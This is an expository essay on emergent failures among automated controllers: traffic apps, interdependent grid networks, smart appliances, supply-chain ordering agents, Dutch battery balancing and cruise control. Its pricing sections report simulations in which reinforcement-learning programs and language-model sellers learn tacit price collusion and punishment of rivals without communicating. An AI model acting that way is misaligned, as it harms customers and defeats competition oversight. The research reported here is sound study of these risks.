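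The arithmetic assumes that drivers find the fastest route. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, cite a study that put GPS units in many vehicles and found that only about a third of drivers took the fastest route. To see what an app would change, they simulated individual cars on Braess's layout. Each simulated driver received travel times predicted from the number of cars currently on each road, sometimes ignored them and chose at random, and could change route when the way ahead was blocked. The cars still settled into the slow arrangement at traffic densities where the paradox was possible. Apps may therefore make real drivers behave more like the ideally informed drivers in Braess's example, and so slow traffic on a road layout like his.

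Traffic has improved in several cities after a road closed, including Seoul, which demolished an urban motorway. These cases fit the paradox but don't prove it, because some people stop making a trip when a road disappears, which also reduces traffic.

The paradox occurs only when drivers choose their routes independently, without cooperating (Nagurney, 2020). A company that guides a large share of the traffic could send just 500 drivers over the link, or none. Google did something similar in its ten-city experiment, when it steered a small share of trips away from congested roads. A single dominant supplier is a danger when all its forecasts share one error, but it could be an advantage here if it aims to reduce the average travel time and its customers accept sometimes getting the slower route.

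The drivers do compute something together, but only the solution to one mathematical problem, which nobody set. Acemoglu and colleagues build on an older theorem that drivers who each look for a faster route end up, as a group, minimising a certain total. For each road, this total adds the travel time with one car on it, then with two, and so on up to the number of cars using it. In the example, the total falls from 220,000 to 160,000 when the link opens. That total is of no practical interest, and the time people actually spend driving rises from 260,000 minutes to 320,000.

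### Networks that need each other

Power stations depend on computers for control, and those computers depend on the stations for electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) built an exactly solvable model of this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. The model has two randomly linked networks of equal size, and each node in one is paired with a node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main surviving cluster of its own network.

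Their equations describe a cascade stage by stage. Suppose each node has four links on average, and an accident destroys half the power stations.

1. The destroyed stations take their computers down with them, leaving 50% of each network. The surviving stations have lost many of their links, and some are now cut off. Only 40% of the original number are still in the main cluster.
2. The computers paired with the cut-off stations lose power. The remaining 40% are scattered at random through the communication network, and only 25% of the original number still hang together.
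3. Stations without a working computer shut down, which breaks up the power network further. About 13% remain.
4. The surviving computers are now too sparse to form any large cluster, and everything stops.

If the power network didn't need computers, the failures would have stopped at the first stage, with 40% of its stations still working. The table compares the two cases for different amounts of initial damage.

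| Initially destroyed | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38.6% | 54% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 70% | 9% | 0 |

A single random network keeps a large cluster as long as the share of nodes that escape the initial damage exceeds 1 divided by the average number of links per node. For two interdependent networks, the share must exceed 2.4554 divided by that average. (The paper's abstract prints 2.445, but its derivation gives 2.4554.) With an average of four links per node, the thresholds are 25% and 61.4%, so the single network can survive losing almost 75% of its nodes, but the interdependent pair can survive losing only 38.6%.

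The interdependent networks also collapse more abruptly. As damage increases, the single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, but the interdependent networks still have 31% of their nodes working at the threshold, and slightly more damage brings that to zero. Someone who extrapolated from the share of nodes working at lower levels of damage would therefore overestimate how much more the networks could withstand.

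A few well-connected hubs usually help a single network withstand random damage, because most accidents miss them. In the interdependent model, however, networks with more uneven connections collapse sooner, because a hub may depend on a node that has only one link and is easily cut off.

These results depend on how completely one part relies on another. In the model, a station stops the moment its computer does, with no backup battery, local controls or staff to run it by hand. A node also stops when it loses its connection to the main cluster, although a real town with its own generator can sometimes keep its lights on.

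Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, reached a different conclusion by modelling a different kind of link between networks, one that carries excess load. In their model, a node that reaches its load limit sheds one unit to each neighbour, which may push some neighbours over their own limits. Physicists call this a sandpile model because adding one grain to a sandpile can set off an avalanche. The researchers dropped two million units of load, one at a time, on two networks of 2,000 nodes, where each node had three links within its own network. They then varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network.

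Adding some links between two almost unconnected networks cut by about 70% the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network. The links help because most cascades are small, and the neighbouring network can usually absorb the excess load. The risk was lowest at a share of around 7.5%, or roughly 150 links. Beyond that point it rises again, because more cascades arrive from the other network and the added links let both networks carry more load, which feeds larger failures.

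The best number of links for one network isn't the best for everybody. Across the two networks together, the largest cascades grow modestly with every link added. Moving existing links so that they ran between the networks, which kept the total capacity the same, hardly increased the largest system-wide cascades, so the extra load was the main cause of the growth. When one network had a higher capacity than the other, its owner would want about 30% of nodes linked, while the owner of the weaker network would want about 5%, so two grid companies that both understood the model could still disagree about how many lines to build between them.

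Together, these models imply that whether interconnection makes infrastructure fragile depends on the type of link. Failure spreads through links that a system needs in order to work, but links that let it send excess load elsewhere can contain failure, up to a point. A cable between two power grids may well do both.

Grid engineers have a more basic objection to both models. Electricity flows over every available path at once according to physical laws, rather than passing from neighbour to neighbour, so when a line fails, a distant line may overload while the next one along is fine. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't obey these laws, but point out that real blackouts follow a similar pattern of sizes to the failures in their model, with many small ones and a few enormous ones.

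Engineers have measured how much the physics matters. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010) compares measures based only on the pattern of connections with the size of the blackout that a power-flow model produces for the same damage. The general trends partly matched, but agreement on individual cases was weak, and the paper warns that judging a grid by its connections alone can mislead. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, agree that grids and their control networks can cause each other to fail, but consider the power-flow equations essential for studying how. They also designed a response that first identifies the failures nobody can prevent because a part is physically cut off, then redistributes power so that the remaining communication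 equipment stays on and no line overloads. In many of their scenarios, it saved nearly as much of the system as possible.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) is the sharpest challenge to Buldyrev's result. It compares a simple model, in which failure spreads by contact, with models that include the physics of power grids. The grid was much more vulnerable in the physics-based models than in the simple one, but tighter coupling between power and communication made it less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. This is plausible, since communication lets operators notice an overload and act on it before it spreads. Buldyrev and colleagues' proof is still mathematically valid, and the abrupt collapse it describes remains a real possibility for any system whose parts cannot work alone. For power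 grids, though, the physics-based results deserve more weight.

### Unstable, chaotic and unpredictable in practice

A system can be unstable without being chaotic, and unpredictable in practice without being either, although people often use the three words interchangeably.

A system is unstable if a small disturbance grows instead of fading. The grid with seven late controllers is unstable but predictable, because its equation gives the imbalance at any later step. A small error in the starting figure changes the forecast by the same proportion. If the original shortage was 101 megawatts instead of 100, every later value is exactly 1% larger.

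In a chaotic system, the values stay within fixed bounds, but such errors soon dominate the results. A standard example is the rule that replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). After eight steps, a starting value of 0.300 gives 0.448, while 0.301 gives 0.719. The rule is simple and involves no chance, yet forecasting the fiftieth step would require a starting value accurate to many decimal places. The problems with the late batteries and Braess's drivers can arise without chaos.

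Braess's slow arrangement is bad because it is so stable. Any driver who leaves it loses five minutes and soon returns. A planner with the road map and the number of drivers could calculate the 80-minute trip before the link opened, but a single driver, or an app company that counted only its own users, could not.

A failure is unpredictable in practice when it could be forecast in principle but nobody has what the forecast requires. Sometimes what's missing is detailed information about the network. Buldyrev and colleagues point out that in a network of limited size, damage close to the threshold destroys some systems and spares others with the same number of nodes and the same average number of links. The outcome depends on exactly which nodes fail and how they connect. The range of damage where the outcome is uncertain narrows slowly as networks grow, by a factor of ten for every hundredfold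 increase in size. In the sandpile model, someone who knew the load on all 4,000 nodes could tell which ones a single extra unit would topple, while the averages would give only the odds of a large cascade.

In other cases, as in the imagined city, the missing information is split among different owners. Each of the seven battery owners knows its own 10% but not the total response *k*. The grid operator doesn't know *k* either, but could estimate it from how disturbances die away. When *k* is close to the limit, disturbances swing at a steady rhythm and fade slowly. With six controllers and a two-step delay, the swings repeat about every ten steps, and each peak is only about 5% smaller than the last. An operator who saw that pattern in the record could tell that *k* was very close to the limit, without knowing who owned the batteries.

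## Simulations of many automated controllers

A single equation could describe the seven late batteries because they all followed one rule and kept no history. When each controller has its own history, or changes its rule as it learns, researchers usually simulate every controller step by step. A simulation can show that an effect is possible and which settings matter, but it can't show how often the effect occurs in real systems, because the researchers choose the settings.

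### Flexible appliances and a common price

Some electricity use, such as running a washing machine, can wait. Economists have long hoped that a varying price would move this flexible demand to times when power is plentiful. *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) tested the idea on one million simulated consumers who all see the same price and never communicate.

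Each consumer has a limit between 0 and 1, which is the highest price they will currently pay. The market price varies around an average of 1. If the price is at or below the limit, the consumer buys one unit of power. This meets the need for a while, so the limit drops to a random value between 0 and its old level. If the price is above the limit, the consumer buys nothing. The limit then usually stays the same, but with a probability of 1 in 1,000 it rises to a random value between its old level and 1, because the unmet need, such as a pile of washing, has grown.

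Over ten million steps, average demand was 979 units per step, so each consumer bought about once every thousand steps. But at the peaks, roughly 100,000 consumers bought in the same step, pushing demand to more than a hundred times the average.

If the consumers had bought at independent times, early and late washes would have cancelled out, and total demand would almost always have stayed between 880 and 1,080. Their purchases don't average out because everyone receives the same price. During a long spell of high prices, more and more consumers' limits rise while nobody buys. When the price then falls to 0.5, every consumer whose limit has risen above 0.5 buys at once. Adding another million consumers would double both average and peak demand.

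Prices below 0.5 occurred in only 0.14% of the steps but accounted for 16% of all purchases. Consumers benefited, paying 0.65 on average when the average price was 1. The supplier could not reliably predict demand from price, because few buyers were left when a second low price came soon after the first. Demand at the same price could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The peaks appeared with every price series that Krause and colleagues tried, including one based on a century of the Dow Jones share index. They were nearly as large when consumers bought ten times as often. In all these runs, however, the prices were fixed in advance, so they did not respond to demand. In a real market, a rush to buy would raise the price and lead some consumers to wait, which could flatten the peak. If the price changed late, it could instead cause swings like those of the delayed batteries. The model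 can't show which of these would happen.

It also leaves out consumption that can't be postponed. Suppose that lighting, cooking and other such uses draw 19 times as much power as flexible appliances do on average. A hundredfold peak in flexible demand would then multiply total demand by about six. That would still be disastrous, but the danger depends on how much of the load is flexible.

Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?*, added a simple electrical circuit, so that the appliances changed the voltage they measured. In one simulation, smart fridges postponed cooling whenever the voltage fell below a threshold. After a sudden drop, they all postponed cooling together and the voltage rose sharply. They all reacted to the rise, which caused a second, much deeper drop. The swings continued after the original problem had gone, even though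 every fridge correctly followed a rule meant to steady the voltage.

The swings disappeared when each fridge waited a random time before reacting, provided the settings were right. In a second simulation, washing machines responding to a common price caused voltage drops. These became much smaller when each machine measured the voltage in its own part of the circuit before switching on. A similar check might also help in the Dutch neighbourhoods whose batteries followed a national price.

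Nardelli and Kühnlenz also explain why a small trial can mislead. If 1% of appliances avoid an expensive evening hour, they reduce the peak, but if 10% do, they may create a new peak just afterwards. Their circuit uses direct current and doesn't model an actual grid, so it can't show whether the new peak would start to appear at 5% or 50%.

### Pricing programs that learn

Fridges and washing machines with fixed rules can synchronize, but only programs that learn can find a new strategy. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two programs that sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. Both use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimated profits.

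1. Each program reads the two prices from the previous period. There are 15 possible prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations.
2. The program finds that situation in its table, which has an estimate of long-run profit for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, and picks the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks at random instead, so that it tries everything. At first it always does this, but after a million periods it does so only about 2% of the time.
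3. A standard demand formula determines how much customers buy from each seller, and the program receives its profit.
4. The program updates the one estimate it has just tested:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation).

Here *α* is the weight on new experience, 0.15 in the main experiment, and *δ* is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. A run ends when neither program's choices have changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers did 1,000 runs.

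At competitive prices, neither seller could earn more that period by changing only its own price. At monopoly prices, the two sellers' combined profit is as high as possible. On a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits, the programs' final profits averaged 85%. No one had told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to exchange messages.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices would raise profits. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make and had a competitive price of about 1.47. In the next period, the other program dropped its price to around 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven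 periods. Economists call this response a punishment because it makes the original cut unprofitable. It did so in more than 95% of cases.

The most telling result was that after a small price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period before returning to the high price. A system that merely drifted back to its resting point would not do that. When the researchers removed the programs' record of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared.

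The return to high prices is emergent behaviour, and it has a little of the persistence that the collective-intelligence claim requires. In 92% of the runs, the pair returned to its usual prices from any of the 225 situations. But the two tables already contained the way back, and the pair could solve only this one problem.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The most obvious objection is the time that learning takes. With mid-range settings, the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, though, and firms could train their programs in a simulator first. Newer methods also learn faster. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Frick found that one such method reached high prices with far less training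 than Q-learning.

A program trained in advance learns to coordinate with one particular partner. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A regulator who tested one of these programs on its own could easily miss the coordination.

Real markets are also more complicated. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and it was below 60% when a seller entered and left at random. The experiment did not include lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether the firm cut its price to win customers or because its supplies became cheaper. In a separate article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues call collusion by algorithms a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess. That seems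 fair, since their experiment shows that simple programs can find a collusive strategy without help but provides little evidence about how many markets would allow it.

The time objection is weakest in finance, where programs can trade millions of times in days or even hours. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, describes a simulated market in which market makers follow a fixed pricing rule while traders with private information learn how much to buy or sell. Again without communicating, the traders learned to react less strongly to what they knew, which kept their profits above the competitive level. Prices then reflected less of the traders' information, and other investors found it harder to trade.

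*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that this happened in two ways. One was the threat of punishment, as in Calvano's experiment, which worked only under limited market conditions. The other was a shared learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". For example, a program that tries a bold trade and loses by bad luck might avoid bold trades from then on. If all the programs learn the same way, they all become too cautious and profit from it. This second route requires no strategy, and it persisted even in efficient markets.

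Language models start with an advantage over Q-learning because their training text includes much economics. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates sellers that compete repeatedly on price, each run by DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Each seller received its own price, sales and profit, and usually its rivals' past prices, but not the formula for demand. "Patient" sellers had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and impatient sellers had instructions to focus on immediate profit.

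| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning program | 2 to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The patient sellers often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written reasoning. But collusion weakened when the sellers differed in aims, data or type of program. Keppo and colleagues link this to field data on petrol stations, where margins rose only if all the local competitors used pricing software. A difference in model size did not weaken collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The markup was higher with three sellers than with two, though it took longer to develop,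 and it almost vanished with five.

Language-model sellers can also avoid competition even when they don't set prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which firms chose how much of several products to make, and divided the market by specialising in different products. These firms also could not communicate directly.

### Orders that swing more than sales

Grocery suppliers have struggled with a related problem since long before AI. Small changes in what customers buy cause large changes in orders to factories. Economists call this the bullwhip effect because a small flick of a whip's handle produces a large movement at its tip.

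A sensible-looking rule is enough to produce large swings in orders. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a distributor each handle 100 cases a week, and each tries to have two weeks' sales in stock or on order. One week, the shop sells 110. It orders 110 to replace those and 20 more to raise its reserve, or 130 in all. The wholesaler's sales have risen by 30, so it orders 130 plus 60, or 190. The distributor's have risen by 90, so it orders 190 plus 180, or 370, from the factory. A 10% rise in the shop's sales has almost quadrupled the factory's orders. If the shop sells 110 again the next week, it orders 110, the wholesaler orders only 70, and the distributor orders nothing because it already has too much.

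Managers and students have experienced this in the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. They can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take weeks. Stock costs money, and unfilled orders usually cost more. People tend to forget goods they have ordered but not yet received, so they order them again. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts that Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that showing players the stock levels along the chain reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

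In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Older models had about twice the students' costs. Newer models did much better. The costs of Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, were 77% lower than the students' with no adjustments, and up to 80% lower with better instructions, shared data and a spending limit.

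The average hid a good deal of variation. The researchers ran the same 25-week game 30 times with identical customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Typical variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
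| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Language models can give different answers to the same question, and the supply chain amplified these differences. In a given week, the retailer's orders barely varied between runs, but the distributor's and factory's varied widely, and the spread grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought four units every week, so changing demand could not have caused it. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, which suggests that the problem was the model's ordering policy and not just random noise.

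Training worked only when the roles learned together. In joint training, all four used one model that learned from the experience of the whole chain, although each copy later acted on its own information. When each role had a separate model that learned only from its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The researchers attribute the difference to system-wide feedback. But their best joint version, like the separate models, scored each decision by that role's own costs, so the improvement may have come from the pooled experience. Either explanation suggests a problem for real supply chains, where separate companies are likely to train separate systems on private data.

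*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), a later test with stronger models, found no bullwhip in normal weather. In its simulation, a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory order every day for 40 days, while customers buy between 0 and 8 units a day at random. With all four models tested, orders in normal weather varied less than customer demand at every stage. With a formula that imitates human players, the variance of the factory's orders was 3.76 times that of demand. However, all four models had higher costs than a simple formula that orders up to a fixed target, partly because some of them held a lot of stock.

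The researchers then added a storm. On day 11, every company received a warning that the port between the factory and the importer had a 50% chance of closing. Four days later, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. If the port closed, it stayed closed for three days from day 17. A benchmark formula ordered enough extra stock at the importer to cover the expected shortage.

| Model | Cost above the simple formula in normal weather | Extra orders relative to the benchmark, when the update said 70% | Average cost added by the warnings |
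|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 0.9 times | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 1.8 times | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 3.3 times | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 2.4 times | 169 |

Three of the four models over-ordered. They placed most of the extra orders before the update and could not cancel them once it arrived. The warnings raised costs for Opus and Sonnet in all ten demand patterns tested. The increases for Terra and Sol were small enough to be due to chance. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler stocked up by draining the inventory of the importer, the only company that the closed port would cut off. When the port did close after a 70% warning, the importer's backlog tripled.

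The warning was a shared signal, like the price in Krause's market, and the harm did not depend on language models. Joo and colleagues also ran the fixed formula over 1,000 demand patterns and found that the harm depended on which companies responded, as well as how strongly. When only the importer added a reserve matching the expected shortage, the warnings barely changed the chain's cost. When all four companies did so, the warnings raised the cost by about 63, roughly a tenth of the normal total.

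These chains had one product and one port, and the language models were tested on only ten demand patterns, with little reasoning time. The models were also told to minimise the cost of the whole chain, which few real companies would do at their own expense. *MANGO Arena* (2026) comes closer to the conflict between a company's interests and the chain's. It gives each company a separate agent and provides a public message board, which the software screens for proposals to collude. The companies can gain by sharing information, but also by cooperating against their customers.

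## Measurements of systems in daily use

On a real grid, unlike in a simulation, nobody decides how many companies respond to a signal or how strongly, and even the operator may not know. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, invites companies to respond to a public signal and has measured the results.

### Passive balancing on the Dutch grid

Companies that manage groups of power producers or users plan their output and consumption for every quarter-hour. When the plans turn out wrong, the grid operator TenneT corrects the imbalance with reserves, which are plants and batteries it pays to raise or lower their power on its instructions. In passive balancing, a company may also voluntarily depart from its plan to help correct the imbalance. According to TenneT's *balancing markets* page, the company receives the imbalance price if the departure helped the grid and pays if it made matters worse.

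Volunteers learn what the grid needs from TenneT's public *balance delta* page, a table that shows the reserve power in use and its price at one-minute intervals over the last half-hour. A new line appears every minute, but it is already a few minutes old because the data takes that long to process.

Passive balancing saves money because it draws in equipment that can't take part in the reserve market, according to *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026). This equipment is often cheaper, and it can respond before the operator has to activate reserves. Netbeheer Nederland, the grid operators' association, says TenneT therefore activates much less reserve energy than it otherwise would, but gives no figure for the saving. A ban might not end the practice. The study notes that companies react to imbalance prices even where the rules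 forbid it, because the prices reward them for doing so.

The trouble arises because a battery can change its output in seconds, while a gas-fired power station takes minutes. TenneT's automatic reserves must change their output by at least 20% of their capacity per minute, and TenneT can't make them change faster.

Suppose a power station fails and leaves the grid 300 megawatts short. TenneT measures the imbalance directly and has 500 megawatts of reserve, whose output can change by 100 megawatts a minute. Volunteers own another 300 megawatts of batteries, which switch fully on when the public table, which is two minutes late, shows a shortage and off when it shows a surplus.

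| Minute | Reserve in use (MW) | Batteries (MW) | State of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 short |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 200 short |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 200 over |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 100 over |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 300 short |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 200 short |
| 6 | 200 | 300 | 200 over |

The reserve alone would have covered the shortage by minute 3, but with the batteries the grid is 300 megawatts short again every four minutes. The batteries switch on when the reserve has already covered most of the shortage, and switch off just after the reserve has reduced its output to compensate for them. If the batteries' output could change by only 20% of their capacity per minute, the same calculation gives swings of 60 megawatts in either direction.

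Adding batteries makes overshooting more likely because the imbalance doesn't grow with the number of machines used to earn money from it. CE Delft (2025), the consultancy that studied the six Dutch neighbourhoods, describes the imbalance as limited in size and expects the growing number of flexible devices to meet the whole need quickly.

### The swings that TenneT recorded

On 26 March 2025, Netbeheer Nederland sent the energy regulator, ACM, a proposal to limit how fast volunteers may respond, along with measurements to justify it. One graph shows the national imbalance swinging by about 1 gigawatt between 8 and 10 in the morning. The readings below it show four large sites switching on and off very quickly during the same two hours. Netbeheer Nederland thought it implausible that the weather had made all four do this at once.

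A second measure is the difference between the imbalance in each minute and the average for its quarter-hour, which shows how much the imbalance varies within the quarter-hour. This difference rose from an average of around 40 megawatts in November and December 2023 to around 60 megawatts in July and August 2024. Part of the rise could be seasonal, since the comparison is between winter and summer. TenneT later argued that six months would be too short to evaluate a new rule, because the swings probably vary with the season.

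The Dutch grid shares its frequency with the rest of continental Europe. Netbeheer Nederland wrote that the swings were large enough to affect this frequency, and that other operators frequently complained to TenneT about them. In an extreme case, the swings could contribute to an emergency.

The swings also changed the price. *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dutch rules. In most quarter-hours, companies with a surplus and companies with a shortage face the same price. But if TenneT uses both upward and downward reserves, and its net use of them both rises and falls within the quarter-hour, the quarter-hour counts as "regulation state 2" and each company gets the less favourable of two prices. Suppose upward reserve costs €200 per megawatt-hour and the downward price is −€50. In an ordinary quarter-hour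 of shortage, a battery that supplied an extra megawatt-hour would earn €200. In state 2, its owner would pay €50. On the worst days, 75% of quarter-hours were in state 2.

This gives volunteers a reason to stop. Van Rooij (2025), in *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, reconstructed the earnings of Zonneplan, a company that controls customers' home batteries, from January 2024 to March 2025. Revenue from passive balancing had been falling since August 2024, mainly because charging cost more and partly because state 2 had become more frequent. In February 2025, an association of large industrial users told a meeting that some of them had also cut back because the gains no longer justified the effort. But an owner who stops responding bears the whole loss of income, while everyone on the grid shares the benefit of smaller swings.

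The volunteers' rapid switching at the same moments is strong evidence that they contribute to the swings, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute, because a large imbalance from any source would also make them switch together. Two trade associations, Energy Storage NL and Energie-Nederland, accepted that the swings were real and needed a remedy, but said that nobody knew exactly where they came from.

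The measurements also do not prove that every volunteer meant to help. Karimi Madahi and colleagues calculated how a battery owner with perfect foresight could make money by briefly making the imbalance worse. In one Belgian example, the grid has too much power for a quarter-hour, and a battery helps by charging for almost all of that time. For one minute, it instead discharges at full power. This forces the operator to use more expensive reserves and moves the price from about −€85 to −€351 per megawatt-hour, so the owner is paid far more for the power the battery took in. They found similar opportunities under Dutch rules. They showed that this is possible in theory but gave no evidence that anyone has done it.

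The sources don't show how many of the controllers use machine learning. Some follow fixed price rules and others rely on forecasting models. Spectral's *The Dutch Imbalance Market* (2025) reports that fixed rules for switching off wind and solar farms had begun to earn less, or even lose money, and recommends better forecasting models. Spectral is an energy software company that sells such models, so it has an interest in the advice. Still, falling profits may well lead owners to choose software that learns, and TenneT would then face controllers whose behaviour changes with the market.

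### Attempts to calm the grid

TenneT's first remedy was to delay the figures in its public table for longer. From 3 December 2024 it published them about five minutes late instead of about two, expecting fewer companies to react. In February 2025 TenneT reported a slight improvement, though the swings were still larger than it could manage well.

A longer delay may persuade some owners to stop responding, but those who continue will be responding to an older imbalance. Under the delay formula for battery controllers, the grid can tolerate less total response when the signal is older. In the example above, a five-minute delay would widen the swing, taking the grid from 300 megawatts short to 300 megawatts over.

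*Agent-Based Analysis of the Impact of Near Real-Time Data and Smart Balancing* (2025), a simulation study submitted on the same day as the operators' proposal, found a similar effect. It used past imbalances in the German grid and varied the volunteers' behaviour and the published data over many random runs. Passive balancing substantially reduced the amount and cost of the reserves needed, but generally made the frequency more variable. It harmed stability most when the data was published with long delays or rounded into coarse steps. The simulation doesn't establish whether TenneT was wrong to add the delay, because it doesn't show how many Dutch owners would give up passive balancing.

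Later Dutch data offers little evidence that the delay worked. Spectral, a company that trades in the market, reports that TenneT reversed the delay and began adjusting the software that activates its reserves. State 2 had become about 50% more common despite the delay, and had occurred equally often with a two-minute delay as with a five-minute one. Spectral compared periods that also differed in other ways. New participants entered the market, often with small installations, and TenneT joined PICASSO, a European platform for sharing reserve energy. The delay might therefore have prevented an even larger rise.

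The March 2025 proposal would limit how fast a unit could change its output in response to the public table. A unit of up to 500 megawatts could change its output by at most 20% of its capacity per minute, and a larger one by at most 100 megawatts per minute. TenneT chose 20% to match the slowest reserves it accepts. Owners whose equipment could not meet the limit would have to stop responding to the table. The limit would not apply when a plant followed the operator's instructions or corrected its own company's deviation from plan.

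Netbeheer Nederland had considered turning the table off altogether but rejected the idea because TenneT would have to buy more reserve energy, leaving less flexible capacity to prevent shortages and relieve overloaded cables. TenneT was also looking at less drastic options, such as hiding the figures only during swings or publishing them every 30 seconds instead of every minute.

The trade associations advised against the speed limit. They regarded fast equipment as a strength of the future grid, and doubted that forcing a battery to behave like a gas-fired power station would work for long. They also calculated, plausibly, that the limit would still allow swings of the size then causing concern, which was 1 to 1.5 gigawatts within a few minutes. Volunteers with 2 gigawatts of capacity, all limited to 20% per minute, could move 1.2 gigawatts in three minutes. TenneT replied that its reserves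 could keep up with changes at that speed, but that faster changes would make the swings reinforce themselves.

The associations also objected that the rule would be hard to enforce. A battery's meter shows that its output changed, but not why. The owner might be responding to the public table or correcting a forecasting error elsewhere in the company, which the rule would allow at any speed. TenneT had already asked companies several times to stay below 20% per minute voluntarily, but some had refused until it became a formal requirement, because they expected competitors to ignore the request.

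ACM shared the concern about enforcement because its staff could not see how the operators would check whether a unit was reacting to the table. It never had to rule on the limit, because the operators withdrew the proposal on 15 January 2026, as Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026) records. Netbeheer Nederland promised a broader proposal during 2026 that would be easier to enforce. The swings were hard to both trace and regulate because information about who responds to what was missing.

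Publishing the imbalance instantly might help, because owners could see others responding and hold back. TenneT agreed with that reasoning at the February meeting but refused to do it, because instant figures would also make it easier to worsen an imbalance for profit, as in the Belgian example.

Another remedy is to recruit the volunteers into the reserve. TenneT would then tell each battery how much power to deliver, so owners wouldn't have to guess what other batteries were about to do. Van Rooij simulated three ways for Zonneplan to bid its batteries into the reserve market. The best one, which based its bids on electricity prices set at auction a day before delivery, earned more than passive balancing throughout the 15 months. The simulation simplified the bidding, and the reserve market might pay less if many batteries joined. But if the result holds, owners could earn more by following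 TenneT's instructions than by competing to respond to a delayed signal.

### Adaptive cruise control

Researchers can establish cause more easily on a test road, where they can control the first disturbance. Adaptive cruise control uses a sensor, usually a radar, to measure the distance and speed of the car ahead, and adjusts its own car's speed to keep a safe gap. Each system responds mainly to the car in front, so in a line of cars using it, each car's change in speed becomes an input to the controller of the car behind.

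Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a change in speed gets smaller as it passes from car to car. Differences in response that a passenger would hardly notice in one car can have a large effect in a long line. If the first car slows by 2 km/h and each car behind it amplifies the change by 10%, the twentieth car behind the first slows by about 13 km/h. If each car instead reduces the change by 10%, the twentieth slows by about 0.25 km/h.

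In a 2021 study, George Gunter, Daniel Work and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They drove more than 1,200 miles with one car varying its speed and another following with its cruise control on. The manufacturers don't publish their control rules, so the researchers fitted an equation to each model's recorded behaviour and calculated what a long line of identical cars would do. All seven models were string unstable.

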